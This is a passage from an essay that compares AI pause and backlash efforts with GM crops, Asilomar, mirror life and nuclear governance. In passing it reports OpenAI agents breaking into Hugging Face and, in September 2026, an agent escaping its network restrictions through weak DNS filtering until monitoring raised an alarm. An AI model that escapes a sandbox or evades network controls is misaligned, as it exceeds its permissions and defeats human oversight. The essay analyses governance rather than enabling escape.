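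Opinion in continental Europe could still change, because between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or did not know. About half of Europeans also had no clear view of GM food in the late 1990s, but their governments still stopped approvals.

### Trigger events

Harrison distinguished a trigger event from what AI safety researchers call a warning shot, an incident that causes serious harm or shows that AI could cause it. Mad cow disease was a trigger event for GM food but not a warning shot. One of his examples of a possible AI warning shot was a system trying to hack a data center. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face.

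It is hard to tell whether the break-in also changed public opinion. The September polls came two months later, but by then well-known researchers were warning of extinction and, as Ortutay and Sanders note, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Without an earlier poll that used the same questions, nobody can separate the break-in's effect from theirs.

Opposition to data centers, at least, did not depend on the break-in. In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby. Maine's legislature voted for a statewide pause in the spring of 2026. In June, early results showed voters in Monterey Park, a Californian city of 60,000, easily passing a permanent ban (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). This opposition grew from one proposed building to the next,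 without any single shock comparable to the BSE announcement. Harrison probably overemphasized trigger events because the campaign he studied had several.

### Political allies and the power to block

Protesters who want a pause now have allies in Congress. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity."

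These allies have much less power than the European Greens had. The Greens were in government, and a new GM crop needed official approval, which a minority of governments could block. In the United States, a company needs no federal license to train or release a model. To pass a law, Sanders and Casar would need a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

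President Trump opposes them. Even some people who share their fears have not backed the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the two lawmakers but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Public opposition strong enough to stop a GM crop in Europe can therefore leave AI development in America unaffected. Data centers are easier to block because they need land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Opponents can stop one by persuading a single town council or by overruling it in a public vote.

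### Votes and moratoria on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers are buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, along with most other internet services. The industry won only one of the votes. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

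The measures varied a great deal in strength, as did the two attempts to stop construction across a whole state:

| Place | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | Voters banned data centers |
| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Voters banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
| One community in Wisconsin | Voters must now approve any development that costs more than $450 million |
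| One community in New Jersey | Voters opposed data centers in an advisory question |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, the industry's one win |
| New York State | The governor paused permits for data centers that need more than 50 megawatts, for up to a year |
| Maine | The legislature passed an 18-month pause for those above 20 megawatts, and the governor vetoed it |

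Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the result by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Some of the questions were only advisory, and others only added a step. Mahoney also reports that 77 percent of voters opposed the data centers. The country as a whole may be less hostile, because citizens had started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents were already organized. But the hostility extends beyond those towns. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71 percent of people in Ohio favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

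Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's data center moratorium, the first to cover a whole state, on 14 July. It halted $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). It probably has little effect on AI, because the largest data centers had mostly gone to other states, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Some legislators wanted stricter limits, and in early December a stricter bill was on its way to Hochul, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

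Maine's governor, Janet Mills, wrote that a pause would be "appropriate" given the effects of large data centers elsewhere on the environment and electricity rates, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws. But she vetoed the bill because legislators would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill.

Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that supporters of AI feared New York's example would spread. Strict rules on GM crops spread in Europe, but strict rules on data centers are less likely to. A seed company has to satisfy European rules to sell in Europe, but an AI company can serve customers in New York from a data center in Texas. Harrison expected AI companies to avoid strict states this way.

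### Electricity bills or catastrophe

People who voted against data centers mostly gave reasons unrelated to AI escaping human control. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and the noise of cooling systems. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Jamil Davis, an organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. According to Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, Hochul also cited utility bills and natural resources to justify her order, and she has promoted the use of AI within New York's government.

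Fear of catastrophe may have moved some voters, since ballots don't record people's reasons. But anyone who cites the 41 measures as a vote against superintelligence is claiming support that most of these voters never expressed. Worry about jobs is another separate issue. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was losing his work to self-driving trucks, which a ban on data centers in his town would not prevent.

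The campaign against GM crops was also mixed. Harrison describes a coalition of environmental, consumer and religious groups and farmers. Some members feared the food was toxic, some wanted to protect wild plants, and others thought moving genes between species was wrong. They could work together because keeping the crops out of fields and shops would satisfy all of them.

Opponents of AI share no such remedy. A company could meet most of the neighbors' objections by building its own power plant, recycling its water and hiring local people, without making its AI any safer. It could also stop training more capable models and still push up electricity bills by running the ones it has.

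Local bans might slow dangerous AI by making computing power scarcer, but the effect would be modest. Suppose computing power for AI would otherwise double every year, and bans prevent a tenth of the new construction. After a year, capacity would have grown by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2, a delay of about four weeks (log₂(2/1.9) years). The real delay would be shorter if companies built some of the blocked capacity elsewhere.

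The votes do support Harrison's advice to protesters. He thought that estimates of the chance of extinction would not get people to protest, and that campaigners should talk about injustice and name the companies responsible. Opponents of data centers have done this. In Memphis, Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Mahoney traces much of the national movement to that dispute. Their success does not show that the same approach would work against superintelligence, which is not a local source of pollution that nearby residents can oppose.

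### Customers, governments and places to protest

Shoppers gave up nothing by refusing GM food, but many people already use AI and would miss it. Dessewffy finds that people in the nine countries use AI, see its benefits and want rules instead of bans. A general rejection of AI is therefore unlikely, but companies could still face limits on future models, because a pause in training would leave today's chatbots running. Harrison also cites a YouGov poll in which people who used AI more often were more worried about it.

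AI has no obvious counterpart to the supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients. AI companies offer many products directly to the public, often free. Harrison doubted that a boycott would hurt companies that were already losing money while pursuing a larger prize.

Employees may have more influence than customers. In 2018, after about 3,000 Google workers objected to a project that analyzed drone video for the Pentagon, the company said it would not renew the contract. OpenAI's staff also had some success when they opposed Greg Brockman's political donations. Harrison worried that disruptive protests would alienate sympathetic employees. GM campaigners who pulled up crops did not have to consider this, because they had no comparable allies inside Monsanto.

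Governments are also much more reluctant to restrict AI than they were to restrict GM crops. European governments wanted a biotechnology industry, but none of them thought that going without a kind of maize would leave it at a rival's mercy. Trump spoke of AI in those terms in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China (quoted by Roll Call). But in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, a little under half of adults gave high priority to competing with China, far fewer than wanted AI kept under human control. The belief in a race still makes a national pause harder to win than a halt in crop approvals was, because a president can say that any delay helps China.

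Data centers, like GM field trials, give opponents of a technology a physical site to target. GM field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, and Harrison attributes part of the drop to activists who destroyed crops. The halt in approvals also removed much of the reason to run trials, so it is unclear how much the destruction contributed. Security added £180,000 to the cost of one British wheat trial.

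But a company that loses a site for a data center can do the same computing at another, while GM crop companies that lost a field trial lost data they needed to win approval. Harrison also advised against sabotaging the supply of computer chips, which he expected would reduce public support for protesters without changing what the companies did.

### What each side would count as success

Harrison asked only whether protest could work, and he agrees that Europe regulated GM crops too strictly. On that view, the European campaign was effective but a mistake. A backlash against AI could be a similar mistake if it delayed medical research or other benefits without preventing any disaster.

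The Sanders-Casar bill carries some of this risk. Casar says that it would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Yet the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. Chatbots can already deceive humans, so a literal reading of the rule might cover products that millions of people use. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how the new department applied it.

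A backlash could also achieve its aims without reducing the danger that researchers fear most, a loss of human control over AI. If New York ends its pause with rules that make data centers pay for grid upgrades and limit their water use, residents will have what Hochul promised them. Companies will also be satisfied if they can then build without further protest. But the rules would do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control, and they might do harm if politicians concluded that they had dealt with the public's worries about AI.

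## Pauses, self-regulation and treaties: earlier models applied to AI, 2015 to 2026

Voters can keep a data center out of their town, but they have little influence over which models a company trains elsewhere. AI researchers have themselves tried to limit which models companies train, often by copying the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 and met at Asilomar the following year.

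The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks, gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in January 2017. At the second meeting, participants revised a draft list of principles in small groups and kept only those that at least 90 percent of them supported, according to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The 23 that remained, published as FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), state that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should strictly control any system that can improve or copy itself.

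The AI principles were easier to agree on because they were so general. The biologists' rules of 1975 specified which cabinet and which strain of bacteria a scientist should use, while the AI principles gave developers no specific instructions and nobody could enforce them. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both signed, and their companies went on to compete with each other. By 2023 FLI itself complained that AI developers were not planning for the risks with the care the principles called for.

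In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) object to the whole Asilomar model. The 2017 meeting was open only to invited guests, many of whom had money at stake in AI, and the public could only read the result. At a meeting in 2000, organizers of the 1975 conference and others had already concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology. In 2008 Paul Berg wrote that publicly funded scientists should work out rules with the public early, and that once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late."

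Company scientists already dominated much of AI by 2017, so Berg's warning applies. Blue and Hogan are also right that the guest list was narrow, but a wider one would not have fixed the main weakness, which was that the principles were not binding. Citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts, influenced recombinant DNA research because the city council could turn their advice into law.

The format remains popular. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar for the "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares" conference to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026), by the conference's Secretariat, followed.

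### The pause letter of 2023

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 31,000 people have since signed. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited Asilomar as a precedent.

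| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Advanced AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists, some of whom did such experiments | FLI staff, who had consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits |
| What they wanted to stop | Particular kinds of experiment | Training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4" |
| Who had to agree | Every laboratory that could join DNA, a small but growing number | A handful of companies |
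| What funders could enforce | NIH paid for much of the American work, and from 1976 it required grantees to follow its rules | Very little, since private investors paid for the training and wanted it to continue |
| Proposed length | Until a conference early in 1975 | At least six months |
| Result | Everyone observed it | No leading company stopped |

In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July.

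Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organization RAND, attributes the success of the 1974 moratorium to a small community that shared norms and agreed that the risks were real. He finds no such agreement about AI. The number of laboratories cannot explain the difference, because FLI needed fewer of them to agree than Berg did.

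Two months after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its letter calling for a pause, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on the risk of extinction, but their companies kept training. A biologist who observed the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments risked losing a discovery to a rival, but the rivals were waiting too, and all of them expected to resume. An AI company that stopped alone could have lost customers and investors. FLI hoped that a joint public commitment would relieve this competitive pressure, but it had no way to secure one.

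The 1974 request also came from scientists who were pausing their own experiments, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop.

### The company pauses of 2026

Vermeer thought a pause might have better prospects after an incident that made the public sharply aware of catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least partly such an incident, and companies began to stop work, though one at a time. In August, OpenAI described a two-week training pause (Kahn, 2026).

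On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its network restrictions, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing newspaper report. The agent was supposed to find information with a built-in search tool, but it tried to reach a search engine directly. When that failed, it reached a public chatbot by exploiting weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

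OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT kept running. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now has no live internet access. The pause was more like an airline grounding its planes to fix a fault than the 1974 moratorium, when biologists stopped before anything had gone wrong.

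Anthropic's delay was more like the biologists'. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

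Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Both can be right, because a long pause by one company can delay the world's first dangerous system only briefly. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of being the first to build such a system, and would then be ten days ahead of the next company. If it waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the system arrives ten days later than it would have. In the other three cases, another company is first anyway and the pause changes nothing, so the average delay is two and a half days. These numbers are invented, but they show why pauses by single companies do so little to slow the field.

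A pause can still reduce risk if the company uses the time well, for example to close a gap in a network filter or protect weights from thieves, even if the next model arrives on nearly the same date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this point to Fortune (2026) in September. He wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down", and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

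More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, sought something similar that summer when they asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists objections, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The company pauses show that this is partly true, but they also show why the employees asked, since a company that stops alone loses much more than others gain.

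### Mirror life

Biologists recently turned away from research toward creating mirror bacteria, long before it could succeed. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth almost always uses just one. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, for example, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

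In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without provoking much of a defense. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would mostly be unable to attack it. It could not digest much ordinary food, but it might still grow and spread by using nutrients that have no handedness.

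The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. The biologists at Asilomar had paid little attention to anything more than about five years off, so this case is useful evidence that scientists can act on a speculative risk a decade away.

The 38 scientists gave up little, however. No company was selling mirror bacteria. The most promising medical use of mirror biology is in drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can make those molecules without a living mirror cell, and the scientists wanted that work to continue. In AI, the systems that frighten researchers are also the ones that customers pay for, so a company cannot stop making them without losing its product.

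As of 2026, nobody has built a mirror bacterium, and restraint still depends mainly on scientists and funders choosing not to try. If that restraint lasts, nobody will learn whether the warning about mirror bacteria was correct. Scientists and funders have not agreed on how close to building one a laboratory may come. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also be a large step toward a mirror cell.

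### Four earlier technologies

Vermeer examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering because influential people were already proposing to govern AI like one of them. He compared the four on features that affect how well anyone can control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it pose security or safety risks? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
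| Does it have both civilian and military uses? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to enter the field? | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Are there physical things to control? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer notes that the "no" for military uses of genetic engineering describes policy at the time of Asilomar, but Soviet scientists later reportedly used recombinant DNA to develop weapons.

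Encryption is the least familiar of these cases in debates about AI, and the most discouraging. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, tried to keep strong encryption from spreading. It had some success after 1979, when it consulted academics and agreed with them on limited reviews of their research. But banks and online shops later needed encryption too, and the government kept restricting exports without their support. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost sales. The weakened versions that companies made for export left security holes that experts were still finding decades later.

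Vermeer's conclusions are conditional:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may work, including an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.
- If AI poses little risk, governments could fund research and leave most standards to private groups, as they did with the internet.
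- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls may fail as they did with encryption. Trusted scientific bodies would do better to build agreement on rules, as they did for genetic engineering.

These conditions are more useful than a verdict on which technology AI resembles, because readers can check them as AI changes. In 2026, two of them hold at different stages. Training the most capable models takes huge data centers full of specialized chips, which an inspector could find. After training, a thief can copy the weights like any other file, and the problem looks more like encryption. An agreement modeled on nuclear inspections would therefore have to work mainly before and during training, and it would depend on the security that Anthropic delayed its model to improve.

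### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Some cover the first years after the discovery of fission, others military strategy, international agencies and treaties, or safety rules for power plants. Hatz finds the comparison useful in three ways, even though the technologies differ greatly.

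The comparison with nuclear weapons supplies concepts such as deterrence. During the Cold War each superpower expected to be destroyed if it attacked the other, and some strategists now propose that rival states deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects. The comparison also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Finally, the comparison makes ambitious ideas respectable, because governments seriously discussed giving up control of the most powerful weapon in the world.

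The warning applies to proposals to slow AI. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a way to coordinate a global slowdown or pause, loosely modeled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. But Anthropic also wants tighter limits on the export of advanced chips, and a pause that preserved an American lead could look to Chinese officials much as the Baruch Plan looked to Stalin's officials.

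Verification would be harder too. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, but they cannot tell from outside a data center whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose tracking chips, as the IAEA tracks uranium. Chips are easier to track than software, but unlike uranium they don't emit radiation that detectors can pick up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's second essay includes another possibility, which is to have outside evaluators work within a company with access like an employee's.

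Hatz acknowledges other scholars' points that nuclear weapons are a single case, that the historical record may be biased, and that nobody can test what a different policy would have done in the 1940s. Her method has a further limit. She selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so her sample leaves out anyone who considered the comparison and found no lessons in it. She also counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a benefit of the comparison. That is often fair, but it means the comparison can almost never fail. A better test is whether the nuclear case revealed a problem that people working on AI would otherwise have missed, as the Baruch Plan did.

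The nuclear past was also messier than people who cite it tend to assume. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and that President Eisenhower proposed it partly to promote nuclear energy. Critics of the comparison with AI often say that only nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Röhrlich replies that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof.

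### Objections to reasoning from past cases

People usually cite the earlier case that supports what they already want. FLI cited Asilomar to show that a pause can succeed. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans line up for driving licenses. Kahn answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

People can also draw different lessons from the same case if they cite only part of it. On the Microsoft Research podcast, the law professor Alta Charo explained that the United States does not regulate genome editing itself, only what people do with it. Daniel Kluttz of Microsoft, which sells AI, called this "music to my ears" because his team reviews AI by its uses. But Charo had also described committees at most American universities that must review work with recombinant DNA before it begins. Rules that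 covered only the uses of finished products would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

Hindsight also distorts the cases. The 1974 moratorium looks like a success partly because the feared organisms turned out to be mostly harmless, and nobody knows whether the Asilomar rules would have stopped a dangerous one. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree to pause their research, but much weaker evidence that their rules would have worked.

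A deeper objection to these comparisons is that no earlier technology made plans. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, observes that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval into new institutions, but he accepts that AI agents able to plan and coordinate could break the pattern. His worry about agents is well founded, though his history is a little too comforting, since it counts nuclear weapons as absorbed when they could still destroy much of civilization. Microbes also multiply and spread without human help, but a bacterium stopped by a filter does not look for another exit, whereas the OpenAI agent did in September. Biologists could measure how many weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory and expect roughly the same result next time. A test of whether one AI model can escape is a weaker guide to what a more capable model can do, because that model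 may find a way that nobody tested.

This is a strong reason not to forecast what AI will do from what earlier technologies did, but a weaker reason to ignore how people behaved, because scientists, companies and governments still decide whether to pause, what to inspect and whom to believe. Past cases can also refute sweeping claims about such decisions, such as the claim that scientists never stop promising research. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and some have more recently stopped work towards mirror life.

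The same test also counts against supporters of a pause. In a footnote to the 2023 letter, FLI listed changes to the human germline, meaning genetic changes that children inherit, among the things society had successfully paused. Yet in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. Other researchers knew of his plans and did not stop him. He went to prison for three years, and most scientists condemned him, so the norm had some force. But one laboratory was able to break it, and anyone who proposes a voluntary pause on AI needs to say what would happen if one company broke the pause.
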